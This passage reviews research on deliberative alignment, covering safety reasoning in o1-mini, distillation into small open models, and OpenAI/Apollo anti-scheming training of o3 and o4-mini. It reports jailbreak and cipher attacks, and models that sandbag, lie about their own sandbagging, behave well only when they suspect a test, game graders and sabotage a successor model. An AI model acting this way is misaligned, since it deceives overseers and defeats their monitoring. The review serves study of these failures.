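In a better test of the method, Guan and colleagues varied only the safety data. They trained versions of a smaller model, o1-mini, with safety data in fine-tuning, in reinforcement learning, in both or in neither. The version with both did much better than the version with neither on disallowed content, style and jailbreaks, and the versions with only one came in between.

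According to the researchers, fine-tuning gives the model a strong tendency to reason about safety, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to use that reasoning more effectively. Compounding error may be another reason cloning needs the second stage. If the student misremembers a rule early on, it has to continue from a mistake that the teacher, with the rules in its context, would rarely make. In reinforcement learning, the student trains on its own reasoning, as in DAgger, though the judge scores only the final answer.

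Safety training also made the small model refuse more harmless requests than it did when trained without safety data. The comparison with GPT-4o is consistent with this, because GPT-4o had also been through safety training.

### Reading the rules against remembering them

The paper does not directly compare the student with its teacher. That would require running both on the same test, with the untrained model given the detailed policy for each request, as in step 2.

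Guan and colleagues gave the specification to the version of o1-mini without safety training and had it answer the test requests. This model did worse than the fully trained student, and in many cases worse than the version trained on safety data only during fine-tuning. It had particular trouble with the style guidelines. The researchers conclude that training rules into a model is more reliable than supplying them all at run time.

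But this model had only summaries of the content policies. That made it a realistic alternative to deliberative alignment, since in ordinary use nobody labels each request with a category and the detailed policies don't all fit in the prompt. The comparison doesn't measure what the student lost in distillation, however, because the teacher had the full policy for the right category. The student may have done better because it had learned details that the summaries left out. It had also been trained on filtered examples and with the judge's rewards, which the other model had not.

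A model can also do more at run time than read the rules in a prompt. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) tests a method called ALIGN3, in which a model reasons about behavioural rules, reasons about safety rules, and then revises its whole response. In that study, results were best with all three steps and worst with none. A similar procedure might have narrowed the gap in OpenAI's comparison, though it would have required more computation for every answer. The residual gap between the o-series models and their teacher therefore remains unknown.

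### Does the reasoning cite the right rule?

Guan and colleagues checked how often the model's reasoning refers to the correct policy. They extracted passages containing words such as "policy", "guideline" or "allowed" from each chain of thought. Another model then classified each passage by the category of the specification it came from, if any. The table gives the share of requests for which this category matched the request's own.

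| Correct response | Without safety training | With safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 27% | 75% |
| Give a safe completion | 21% | 91% |
| Comply | 9% | 54% |

The training clearly taught the model to bring up the relevant policy. The model without safety training still scored above zero because its original training included some safety-related text and because the classifier was generous. For example, the classifier would count a general remark that illegal content is not allowed as a citation of the policy on illicit behaviour.

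The 54% citation rate for requests that the model should simply answer is not a poor result, because many of them don't require any mention of a policy. The result for refusals is less reassuring, because in a quarter of the cases where the model should have refused, its reasoning didn't visibly refer to the right category, though it may still have refused.

The test also gives little evidence of how accurately the model remembers a policy's contents. If the model cited the illicit-behaviour policy but got its exception for summaries backwards, the citation would still count as correct. For a student model that has to work from memory, such mistakes matter as much as picking the wrong category.

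### Languages and encodings missing from safety training

To test off-distribution behaviour, the researchers trained another version of o1-mini on safety data with all foreign-language and encoded text removed. An encoding rewrites text in another form, such as a substitution cipher, which can hide a harmful request from a model that reacts only to familiar wording. The encoding test used 250 forbidden requests, each with several encoded versions, and the model failed a request unless it refused every version. The language test used translated jailbreaks and measured how often the model refused.

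| Safety training | Encodings | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% ± 6 | 44% ± 1 |
| Only plain English | 97% ± 2 | 69% ± 1 |
| All data | 95% ± 3 | 68% ± 1 |

The version trained only on plain English did as well as the one trained on the full training data. This suggests that the model learned rules it could apply to requests in unfamiliar forms. In one of the paper's examples, o1 receives a request in a cipher, decodes it in its chain of thought, recognises that the user is asking for help with wrongdoing, and refuses.

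The inputs were new to the model's safety training, but the rest of its training had included other languages and encodings, so it could already read them. The rules were also the same as in training. A harder test would leave examples of one kind of harm out of the safety training and check whether the model still applies the rule against it correctly. The chess students in the earlier section transferred the rules of movement to strange boards much better than they transferred judgement, and changing only the form of a request is closer to testing the rules of movement.

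Nearly a third of the translated jailbreaks succeeded even when the safety data included other languages. The paper gives no score for the same prompts in English, so these failures may be due to the jailbreak techniques rather than the translation.

It is also unclear whether the reasoning about rules made the training carry over. Guan and colleagues think so, but they did not train a version on the same answers without the chains of thought. A model trained that way might have transferred its refusals to other languages too.

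### Criticism

In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers the method excellent for teaching a model which rules to follow and says its results against jailbreaks were better than he would have expected. But he would be alarmed if it were OpenAI's main strategy for making more capable systems safe. In his view, a model can know every rule and still not follow them as people intended, and people can also write the wrong rules.

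Mowshowitz's first specific objection is that the model produces its own training examples and an AI judges them, with no human feedback inside the loop. If the model or the judge starts out with a flaw, training could reinforce it. The paper contains some evidence against this objection. People wrote the specification and supplied some of the labels given to the judge. Human review of the StrongREJECT results also agreed with the automated scores, so the automated grades on that test did not hide many harmful answers. Mowshowitz anticipated this kind of evidence, and he expects human checks of the outputs after training to catch roughly the same problems that other methods were already catching.

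He also worries that a capable model might realise it is being trained. OpenAI first trains the model only to be helpful, then trains it to follow rules that sometimes require it to refuse. A model that realised this could pretend to comply in order to keep its earlier goals. Guan and colleagues report no experiment on this. They acknowledge that future models could develop goals their developers did not intend, and they point to research on monitoring chains of thought for deception. Such monitoring is also a reason to hide the chain of thought from the judge during reinforcement learning.

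Mowshowitz points out that the jailbreaks in the tests were essentially designed for models that don't use deliberative alignment. The encoding results partly address this concern, because the model resisted a type of attack missing from its safety training. But nobody had adapted those attacks to the model's reasoning. KataGo similarly looked very strong until researchers trained an opponent specifically against it.

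A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post asks what a model should do when two rules conflict, or when an action has only a small chance of breaking one. The paper includes an example of the first problem, in which o1 was asked to translate a sentence it would not have been allowed to write itself. In its chain of thought, o1 went back and forth between a strict ban on such content and an exception for text supplied by the user, then settled on the exception, as OpenAI intended. The specification contained the answer, so the example doesn't show what the model would do if the rules left the question open.

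Mowshowitz thinks the method can likewise prevent deception at most to the extent that the specification forbids it. In the anti-scheming training of o3 and o4-mini, researchers later tested a specification that does forbid deception.

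## Safety reasoning copied from large models into small ones

In OpenAI's o-series models, the teacher and the student started as the same network, so the student lacked only the written rules. Small open models, such as those that run on phones, often can't write good reasoning about rules, so researchers have a larger model write it for them. The student then lacks both the rules and some of its teacher's ability. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang tried this with every pairing of seven teachers and six students.

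### Seven teachers and six students

The requests came from STAR-41K, a dataset that sorts harmful requests into eight categories, from harassment to intellectual property. Each category has a policy of about three short rules. The teachers wrote training examples following OpenAI's procedure, and Llama Guard 3, a classifier that labels answers as safe or unsafe, filtered them. The researchers fine-tuned each student on the remaining examples. For four students and three teachers, they added reinforcement learning, using the same classifier to provide the reward.

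Six of the teachers are R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on reasoning from its much larger R1 model. The seventh is QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen family. The students are ordinary chat models.

The table gives the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a set of 2,000 harmful requests disguised with jailbreak techniques. The rate is the percentage of requests whose answers the classifier labeled unsafe, so lower is better. Each column after the first two represents a different teacher.

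| Student | Before | R1 1.5B | R1 7B | R1 8B | R1 14B | R1 32B | R1 70B | QwQ 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 48.1 | 14.4 | 16.4 | 11.6 | 14.0 | 15.4 | 13.7 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.1 | 26.4 | 21.9 | 26.5 | 20.8 | 24.0 | 18.8 | 67.3 |
| Llama 1B | 18.7 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 11.0 | 44.1 | 25.6 | 47.3 | 20.4 |
| Gemma 1B | – | 18.2 | 24.3 | 41.0 | 20.8 | 27.2 | 20.3 | 44.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 24.8 | 20.0 | 22.4 | 25.0 | 25.1 | 35.5 | 28.6 | 35.5 |
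| Qwen 14B | 35.4 | 22.2 | 17.8 | 9.8 | 15.4 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 54.2 |

Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training requests, but they did not reliably produce safer students. The Llama student did best with the 8B teacher and worst with the 70B one, although both teachers are from the Llama family. QwQ and the 32B R1 model are based on the same Qwen model, yet their students average 43% and 25%, respectively. Some other property of the teacher's writing must matter, but the paper doesn't identify it.

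Of the 35 combinations with a known starting rate, 13 left the student less safe on this benchmark, four of them by less than two points. The paper reports one result per combination, so it is unclear how much a second training run would change these figures.

### Whether a smaller teacher is a better one

Shi, Wang and colleagues had found a clearer pattern in *EASE* (2025), where they trained Qwen 1.5B on 10,000 requests from the same dataset and tested it on 250 WildJailbreak prompts. Reasoning models were better teachers than ordinary language models. Among the reasoning models, R1 14B did better than R1 32B and the full R1, while R1 7B was too weak to teach well even after filtering. The researchers suggest that a small student can't follow reasoning far beyond its own ability, which is the capacity gap described in the first section.

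Pathmanathan and Huang say their results contradict this, but for the student that both studies used, the results only partly disagree. R1 14B again did better than R1 32B, but R1 70B did best of all and R1 7B was about as good as R1 14B. At a safety rate of 80%, a test with 250 prompts has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the earlier ranking of similar teachers may be partly due to chance. Averaged over all six students, attack success rises from 20% with the smallest R1 teacher to 25% with the two largest, but the trend disappears without the Llama student.

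The evidence for a capacity gap is better in general reasoning. *TeacherGRPO* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter teacher to write reasoning to which its 0.5-billion-parameter student assigned higher probability. The training also rewarded correct answers and brevity. The teacher's average accuracy on four benchmarks barely changed, from 67.9% to 69.4%, but its student's rose from 39.2% to 45.5%. How well the teacher's writing suits the student therefore seems to matter separately from the teacher's strength, although the reward for brevity may also have helped. The paper did not test safety.

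### The loss of general ability

Weak teachers did more damage outside safety. Pathmanathan and Huang report that Qwen 14B lost 48% to 57% of its general utility with R1 1.5B as its teacher. They don't state the baseline, but the losses nearly match the gap between these scores and those of the same student trained with R1 70B. On GSM8K, the student solved 44.2% of problems with the small teacher and 84.1% with the large one. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, it scored 27.4% with the small teacher, which is close to guessing, and 64.2% with the large one.

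The low MMLU scores probably overstate how much the student forgot. Qwen 1.5B scored 12.6% with the same small teacher, well below chance, which suggests that many of its responses contained no readable answer choice. The testing method also matters. When Shi and colleagues applied their own version of deliberative alignment to Qwen 1.5B and tested it with different software, its MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.4%.

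### Safe on one try and unsafe on the next

Pathmanathan and Huang also sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt from students of R1 14B. For many prompts that got an unsafe answer on the first try, more than half of the eight samples were safe, so the students' failures are partly due to chance.

Suppose a student answers a certain prompt unsafely 30% of the time. A majority of eight answers will be unsafe only about 6% of the time, so a method that could pick out the typical answer would help a lot. But an attacker who asks eight times will get at least one unsafe answer 94% of the time.

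The sample answers show that the student can apply the wrong policy. When a user asks how a mad scientist in a novel might make a virus deadlier, one of the student's answers refuses. Another checks the request against the harassment policy, finds no hate speech and complies. The teacher could not easily make this mistake because its prompt named the relevant category.

A model can also give a safe answer that its reasoning doesn't support. In another prompt, the user asks for little-known comedians whose jokes they could reuse without being caught. After reinforcement learning, the Gemma student wrote in its reasoning that it saw no need to refuse and should offer suggestions, but then it refused. The paper counts this answer as safe.

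### Do unsafe answers come from the original student?

The researchers' explanation is that the student sometimes reverts to its behaviour before the safety training. They compared the trained student $q$ with the original student $b$ in two ways. One was the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, b)$, averaged over the tokens of a prompt and answer. The other was the cosine similarity between the two models' internal vectors after the last token,

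$$\frac{h_q \cdot h_b}{\lVert h_q\rVert\,\lVert h_b\rVert},$$

which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In Qwen 0.5B, unsafe answers tended to have a lower KL divergence from the original model and a higher similarity to it. The similarity separated safe answers from unsafe ones more clearly.

This doesn't establish where the unsafe answers come from. A refusal in the new style will look different from the original student's output simply because it uses phrases that the student rarely wrote. Length could also affect the average divergence. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens of policy reasoning with a divergence of 1.0 per token, followed by ordinary prose with 0.2 per token. If the prose is a 50-token refusal, the average is 0.73, but if it is a 300-token list of instructions, the average is 0.40. The longer answer looks closer to the original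 model even though the reasoning diverged just as much.

The results on harmless questions support this doubt. Accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU fell when the researchers picked the answers least like the original model. Correct answers to ordinary questions therefore also tend to be closer to the original, so closeness may mean that the student is answering rather than refusing.

For some students, the KL evidence even supports the opposite conclusion. When Qwen 1.5B learned from R1 1.5B, picking the answer with the highest KL divergence raised attack success on WildJailbreak from 26.4% to 54.6%. This selection also cut the GSM8K score from 20.0% to 2.0%, so many of the most divergent answers may have been garbled.

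Reversion to the original behaviour also can't explain why some students became less safe after training. The original Llama 1B gave unsafe answers to 18.7% of WildJailbreak prompts. If the trained model only switched between new refusals and old behaviour, its rate could not normally exceed that, but it reached 47.3% with R1 70B as the teacher. Training may instead have weakened the old refusals while leaving the ability to comply.

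As a useful check, Pathmanathan and Huang applied the same selection to ordinary chat models, using the pretrained versions as the originals, and attack success changed by less than 3% on every benchmark. If every refusal were far from the original model, the selection should have helped there too. They conclude that the effect is a by-product of training in reasoning. But the selection can only help if a model gives both safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, and the paper doesn't report how often the chat models did. A better test would match safe and unsafe answers for length and form, and check whether the trained student fails mainly on prompts that the original also failed.

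### Picking the answer least like the original

The selection can be useful even if the explanation is wrong. The program draws eight answers and returns the one whose vector from the network's twelfth layer is least similar to the original student's. The table gives the average percentage reduction relative to a single answer, so a 28.2% reduction would turn an attack success rate of 20% into about 14%. Negative numbers mean more successful attacks or higher accuracy. DAN is a set of 1,405 jailbreaks from online platforms, and StrongREJECT here means 313 forbidden requests without added jailbreaks.

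| Answer chosen from eight | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | GSM8K accuracy lost | MMLU accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −1.5% | 0.3% | −2.6% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Most confident | −46.2% | −75.5% | −87.2% | −6.0% | 5.8% |
| Highest KL divergence | 19.1% | 17.0% | 31.9% | 29.8% | 36.4% |
| Least similar vector | 28.2% | 31.3% | 35.4% | 7.6% | 11.4% |
| Least similar vector, after reinforcement learning | 21.9% | 35.3% | 48.0% | 5.3% | 9.7% |

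The students were more confident in their unsafe answers, so a rule that often helps in mathematics made safety much worse. Results for the least similar vector varied widely around the averages. On DAN, this selection cut attack success from 13.6% to 3.5% for Qwen 14B with R1 14B as its teacher, but it did little for most of the Gemma students. Choosing the best layer for each model and benchmark gave larger reductions, of 42% to 56%, but this choice used the test results, so it shows only what a perfect choice of layer could achieve.

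The GSM8K scores for single answers after reinforcement learning match the scores before it to the last digit in all twelve models, so the 5.3% loss is probably not a new measurement. According to the paper's summary, choosing by KL divergence increased attack success on DAN and WildJailbreak after reinforcement learning. But in the results for individual models, it reduced attack success every time, by an average of about 52% on DAN and 65% on WildJailbreak, more than the vector method did.

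Reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, made little difference to safety. Across the twelve students that received it, average attack success on single answers went from 21.8% to 23.2% on WildJailbreak and from 24.2% to 23.9% on DAN. Reinforcement learning did clearly help in OpenAI's experiments with o1-mini.

The selection also uses up much of the computation that distillation saved, because the program has to write eight answers and run the original student on each. Pathmanathan and Huang did not compare it with the obvious alternative, having a separate safety classifier choose among the eight.

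The selection also added little protection against an adaptive attacker. In the PAIR attack, another language model rewrites a harmful request after each refusal, here up to eight times. The attack succeeded on 88% of requests against the original Llama 1B, 68% after distillation and 66% with selection added. Against Qwen 7B, the figures were 68%, 18% and 18%. The distillation itself therefore helped, especially in the larger student.

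### Reasoning only about suspicious requests

A student that has learned to reason about safety tends to do so for every request, including harmless ones. Shi and colleagues' EASE method adds a second training stage to prevent this. After distilling from R1 14B, they ran the original student on 10,000 disguised harmful requests to find the ones it failed to refuse. They then trained the distilled student on 1,500 of these with the teacher's reasoning, and on 1,750 ordinary tasks and 1,000 openly harmful requests with direct answers or refusals.

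The table gives attack success on WildJailbreak. "Refusals only" means training on the final answers without the reasoning.

| Student | Original | Refusals only | Deliberative alignment | EASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 42.8% | 23.3% | 11.7% | 6.9% |
| Qwen 3B | 46.7% | 18.5% | 11.2% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3B | 32.5% | 12.7% | 11.1% | 3.4% |

The "refusals only" students are close to the control that OpenAI's paper lacked. Reasoning roughly halved attack success in Qwen 1.5B but made little difference in Llama 3B on this benchmark.

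EASE students used safety reasoning on 78% to 81% of WildJailbreak prompts, at most 4.5% of openly harmful prompts, and none of the general tasks. On a common-sense test, Qwen 1.5B's responses averaged 31 tokens with EASE, compared with 317 with deliberative alignment. Its general accuracy hardly changed with EASE.

EASE's advantage over deliberative alignment was smaller on DAN, where Qwen 1.5B did slightly worse with EASE. Shi and colleagues believe the choice of teacher explains the better results on WildJailbreak, which is more likely than familiarity with the prompts. The second stage used prompts from WildJailbreak's training set, but a version without that stage did about as well, at 6.5%. Choosing the requests for reasoning at random instead of by the student's failures raised the rate to 10.2%.

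These rates cannot be compared with those of Pathmanathan and Huang. Both studies tested the original Qwen 1.5B on DAN with Llama Guard 3, but one found an attack success rate of 8.4% and the other 41.9%. Differences in how they generated or graded answers must affect the rates enough to hide many differences between training methods.

An EASE student also has to decide whether a request needs reasoning before it has done any. It answered about a fifth of the disguised WildJailbreak requests directly, and an attacker would have reason to look for more requests that seem too ordinary to need thought. PAIR succeeded on at most 2% of requests against the EASE students, compared with 36% to 42% against the original models, but Shi and colleagues don't say whether the attacking model could adapt its prompts to the trained students.

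## Anti-scheming training of o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI's content policies mostly cover how a model should handle users' requests. A model working alone on a long task can also do harm that nobody requested, for instance by hiding a failure from the person who assigned the work. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that tests models for deception, used deliberative alignment to train o3 and o4-mini against such behaviour.

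The researchers' larger concern was *scheming*, which Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) defines as covertly pursuing misaligned goals. A scheming model has goals its developers did not intend, pursues them across many situations, and knows enough about its own circumstances to act on them. The researchers did not think current models could scheme coherently over the long term, so they measured *covert actions* as a simpler proxy. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines these as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task.

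In one scenario, o3 had to grade a transcript of itself sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on an earlier test. Under the instructions, OpenAI would not deploy o3 if it had sandbagged. In rare cases, o3 recognised the sandbagging, reasoned that nobody was monitoring its chain of thought, and reported that it had not sandbagged. In some other runs, it answered honestly only because it had worked out that the situation was a test of its alignment.

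If covert actions disappear after training, the model may have stopped deceiving people or become better at hiding it. Apollo therefore argues that training against scheming should carry over to situations far from the training data, hold up when the model can tell whether it is being tested, and work on a model that already has a misaligned goal.

### A page of rules

The specification takes up half a page to a page, so it is much shorter than OpenAI's content policies. In abridged form, its five main rules tell the model to:

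- take no covert actions and avoid strategic deception, direct or indirect (AS1);
- treat any instruction or pressure to break AS1 as a violation of OpenAI's core policy (AS2);
- report violations of AS1 (AS3);
- assume, when in doubt, that an action is a violation (AS4);
- refuse and alert a person if it can't satisfy all the rules (AS5).

Under four general principles, GP1 to GP4, the model should also volunteer its reasoning and intentions, let people resolve ambiguities about core principles, make no exceptions for unfamiliar situations, and reject any argument that the end justifies the means.

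A text this short would fit in almost any prompt, so training it into the weights saves little computation. OpenAI did so to make the model base its behaviour on stated principles, hoping it would apply them to cases the training had not covered.

### One kind of deception in training, many in testing

The researchers trained the released versions of o3 and o4-mini with the two-stage procedure described earlier, first cloning filtered examples and then using reinforcement learning that rewarded only the model's actions. The main training environments all involve secret rule-breaking. Each gives the model a rule and a task it can't finish without breaking that rule. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk on the project, Hobbhahn (2025) says the original models often broke the rule and hid it. Training rewarded them for refusing and alerting someone instead.

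A model could earn full marks in these environments by refusing every task. To prevent this, the researchers added environments that look almost identical but have an honest solution. They also checked their environments with two models, a "saint" prompted never to cheat and a "devil" prompted always to cheat. If either got the wrong result, the task was probably confusing or scored incorrectly.

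For testing, other researchers used different methods to build 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. These cover sabotage, sandbagging, misreported facts and reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the intended work. In one, the model receives an impossible programming task and may submit code with a false claim that the task is done. In another, it records measurements above a permitted limit and may falsify the log. Some environments push the model towards a particular goal, while others leave it to act on whatever preferences it already has.

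This is a harder test of generalisation than the encoded requests given to o1-mini, because the type of deception changes, although AS1 forbids every type. In both the tests and the training environments, however, the model would gain by concealing something, and someone has set up the situation to see whether it will. A model could learn to recognise this shared feature.

### How far covert actions fell

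The table gives the share of samples with a covert action and the share in which the reasoning includes a statement that the model is probably being tested.

| Model | Covert actions | Mentions being tested |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.0% | 2.3% |
| o3 after anti-scheming training | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| o4-mini after anti-scheming training | 0.3% | 5.5% |

After anti-scheming training, both models took covert actions about thirty times less often. Each environment flagged suspicious samples based only on the model's actions. About six people then spent several days reading the chains of thought and counted only the samples in which the model clearly meant to deceive, excluding accidents and confusion.

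That method would also exclude a model that deceives without writing down its intention. If training had only taught the models to stop mentioning their plans, the strict count would fall even though their behaviour stayed the same. Hobbhahn estimates that a looser count would roughly double every figure, both before and after training, so this explanation is unlikely to account for most of the fall. But the estimate is rough, and he gave it while explaining the method, not as a separate result.

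The improvement was much smaller on conversations resembling real use. In OpenAI's internal test based on representative ChatGPT conversations, anti-scheming training reduced deception, such as falsely claiming to have improved a user's code, by a little more than half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that the scoring method differs, so the two reductions are not directly comparable. It says it does not fully understand why this one was smaller, but one possible factor is that the models may have recognised the other tests as tests.

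### Citing the rule and breaking it

After training, o4-mini cited the specification in 81.5% of samples. In most cases the models named the right rule and followed it. The remaining covert actions fall into a few patterns:

- The model reasons as if it had never heard of the specification.
- It cites a rule against lying and then lies.
- Very rarely, it invents a principle or reverses a real one, for instance by recalling AS1 as an instruction to lie.

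The third pattern is a failure of memory, which the earlier check on o1-mini's citations could not have detected.

The second pattern shows that citing the specification doesn't always determine what the model does. The researchers had selected training examples whose reasoning cited the specification, so cloning would teach a model to write such citations whether or not they affected its decision. Hobbhahn acknowledges that this stage puts some pressure on the chain of thought.

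Reading transcripts of the original o3 also gave him the impression that some of its reasoning resembled motivated reasoning in people. The model seemed to be trying to finish the task and, despite recognizing that it should not lie, looking for a reason why this case was an exception. The team didn't study this systematically.

### Honest because of the test

A model could do well in both the training and test environments by learning not to deceive anyone, or equally well by learning to detect tests of honesty and be honest during them. The second policy would give no protection in real use whenever the model detected no sign of a test.

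The rise in the table's last column is therefore a problem. The researchers counted only explicit statements that the model was being tested for alignment or honesty. They did not count remarks that the situation might be a simulation, because the models use that word loosely.

Simply comparing samples with and without such remarks would not show whether the remarks matter, since some environments may provoke both more suspicion and less deception. The researchers instead edited o3's reasoning. They took chains of thought that mentioned a test, removed those passages, and had the model continue until it produced a version with no trace of them. Covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. They also inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none, and covert actions fell from 24% to 18%. (The transcript of Hobbhahn's talk has "eval awareness" rising from 13% to 24%, but this must be a slip, because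 OpenAI describes the same experiment and reports that covert actions increased.)

So believing that it is being tested makes o3 behave better, though o3 still took covert actions in 18% of the samples with an inserted remark. Apollo reports that the models often misjudged what a test was looking for, and that they sometimes took the misaligned action even when they had guessed correctly.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the improvement comes from the models' stated awareness of being tested. After training, o3 mentioned being tested in 4.5% of samples. If each mention lowers the chance of a covert action by 11 percentage points, as the removal experiment suggests, mentions prevent covert actions in about 0.5% of all samples, while the covert action rate fell by 12.6 points in total. Even if every mention had prevented a covert action, mentions would account for 4.5 of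 those points in o3 and 5.5 of the 8.4-point fall in o4-mini.

Most of the fall in o3 must then have another cause, but that cause could be awareness that the model doesn't put into words, and editing the text can't remove that. The researchers conclude only that awareness may explain part of the improvement, and the evidence doesn't support anything more precise.

### Awareness from ordinary reinforcement learning

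Apollo and OpenAI also compared an early and a late checkpoint from a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety or anti-scheming training. The share of samples that mentioned being tested rose from 2.0% to 20.6% on the same kind of alignment tests, a far larger increase than anti-scheming training caused.

In 2025, Apollo described this run as experimental. OpenAI's follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), explains that it was part of o3's training, before any safety training. The late checkpoint was not significantly better than the early one at telling real tasks from tests when asked afterwards. It may have become more inclined to think about tests rather than better at spotting them.

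The follow-up studies a broader behavior, *metagaming*: reasoning about grading, rewards or monitoring that the scenario doesn't mention. OpenAI compared the late checkpoint with the released o3, which had since gone through ordinary alignment training.

| Environment | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |
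| Sandbagging with no assigned goal | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

Alignment training almost eliminated both in the first environment, barely affected metagaming in the second, and made both more common in the third. OpenAI suggests that a model that habitually guesses what a grader will reward could get through alignment training by revising its guesses, without adopting the intended reasons. OpenAI can't yet tell whether o3 stopped metagaming in the first environment or only stopped writing about it.

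This affects anti-scheming training because the model may already be reasoning about graders before the training begins. Hobbhahn calls the 2025 experiment "easy mode" for this reason. A model that is highly aware of being tested could recognise anti-scheming training, give the desired answers, and have that strategy reinforced. He reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 54% of samples on his team's strictest measure.

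Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, directly tested how much a grader's preferences influence such a model's behavior. They trained two copies of an o3 checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards completing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then received a programming task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

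A late checkpoint from the capabilities run broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. At an early checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%. These checkpoints had received no safety training, so the results don't describe the released o3, let alone the version trained against scheming. But they make the second policy more plausible. A model this sensitive to its grader might learn from anti-scheming training only that graders reward honesty, which would give it no reason to be honest when it expected no grader. Højmark and colleagues also see preliminary support for this worry in the 2025 study's finding that anti-scheming training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

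Apollo and OpenAI researchers produced both of these 2026 studies, and neither study repeats the anti-scheming training itself.

### A model that already had a hidden goal

Developers might apply anti-scheming training to a model that already has a misaligned goal. To simulate this, the researchers first trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage its successor, which they named "GPT-5". They used the name only for realism, and the model never had access to the real GPT-5.

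The training worked. Given the chance, the model took computing resources from GPT-5 for itself, or imposed alignment requirements so strict that nobody could deploy GPT-5. Training the model to keep one secret also made it much more likely to take covert actions unrelated to GPT-5.

The researchers then gave the model the usual anti-scheming training. Afterwards, it tried to sabotage GPT-5 much less often, and when it did, it tended to be open about it. In some transcripts, the model reasoned that secret sabotage would violate its principles, announced that it was about to sabotage GPT-5, did it, and emailed people to tell them. Hobbhahn counts this as a success because people can respond to sabotage they know about. The result also suggests that part of the training's effect was to make the model less secretive, and that some of the goal remained intact.

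With further effort, the team still found situations in which the model covertly sabotaged GPT-5. The test was also fairly mild because the team had not trained the model to resist anti-scheming training. They therefore did not test Mowshowitz's worry that a model might pretend to comply to keep its goal, though Apollo recommends that others do.

### More training on other skills

Developers often train a model further after its safety training, and customers may too. To test the effect, the researchers gave the anti-scheming version of o4-mini more reinforcement learning, mostly on programming. This used over 100 times as much computation as the anti-scheming training.

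Covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, compared with 8.7% originally, so about 94% of the improvement remained. The share of samples citing the specification fell from 81.5% to 65.8%. In some transcripts, the model acknowledged that deception was wrong but said it would put finishing the task first. Apollo Research describes the model as treating the principles slightly more as suggestions than as strict rules.

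Hobbhahn's broader theory of scheming suggests why further training might do more damage in other cases. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, and developers then add a penalty for lying or cheating. Hobbhahn conjectures that if cheating is still the best way to complete a task, a model under enough pressure will learn to cheat in ways that escape the penalty. He wants to test this by varying the share of flawed tasks in training. If he is right, the amount of further training matters less than how often its tasks reward concealment, and developers can't assume that other runs would do as little harm as this one.

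### Relying on what the model writes

Much of the evidence in this study, including the count of covert actions, the measure of awareness and the editing experiment, comes from reading the models' reasoning. Hobbhahn, who had access to o3's hidden chain of thought for about six months, found it much harder to interpret than published excerpts suggest. Even before anti-scheming training, o3 used words such as "disclaim" and "vantage" in senses that nobody could determine. Its longest chain of thought was about the length of *Macbeth*, and one included a poem. The model might consider scheming, the grader's wishes and the aligned action in turn, then act without indicating which consideration had determined its choice.

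OpenAI says the results depend on being able to read and trust this reasoning, and the field is unprepared for models that know they are being tested but whose reasoning people can't follow. A model can respond to oversight without mentioning tests. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), a test model trained to show this behaviour mentioned being evaluated in at most 1% of episodes on an outside benchmark, compared with 6% to 23% for the original model and a control.

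The same ambiguity affects newer models. According to Forkast, a news site, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The newer model might suspect tests less often, or it might suspect them just as often but mention it less. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that OpenAI also warns in its system card against taking the drop as good news.

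However, OpenAI's own measurements in that system card show slightly more metagaming in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5. Both results can be right because the tests were different and metagaming includes any reasoning about grading or monitoring. OpenAI says developers can treat tests with a lot of metagaming much like tests whose questions the model saw in training. It found hardly any metagaming in simulations of ordinary ChatGPT and programming traffic, so tests built from realistic use may avoid some of the problem.

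Realistic tests would not help detect motives that a model never writes down. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI calls for ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

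## What later training does to rules a model has learned

When OpenAI and Apollo Research trained their anti-scheming version of o4-mini further on programming, it kept about 94% of the improvement from its anti-scheming training. Open models have done much worse under training that looks equally harmless. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) tested nine models that their developers had trained to reason through mathematics, science or code. These models answered most harmful requests, while the chat models they were compared with refused nearly all of them.

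### Arguing past a refusal

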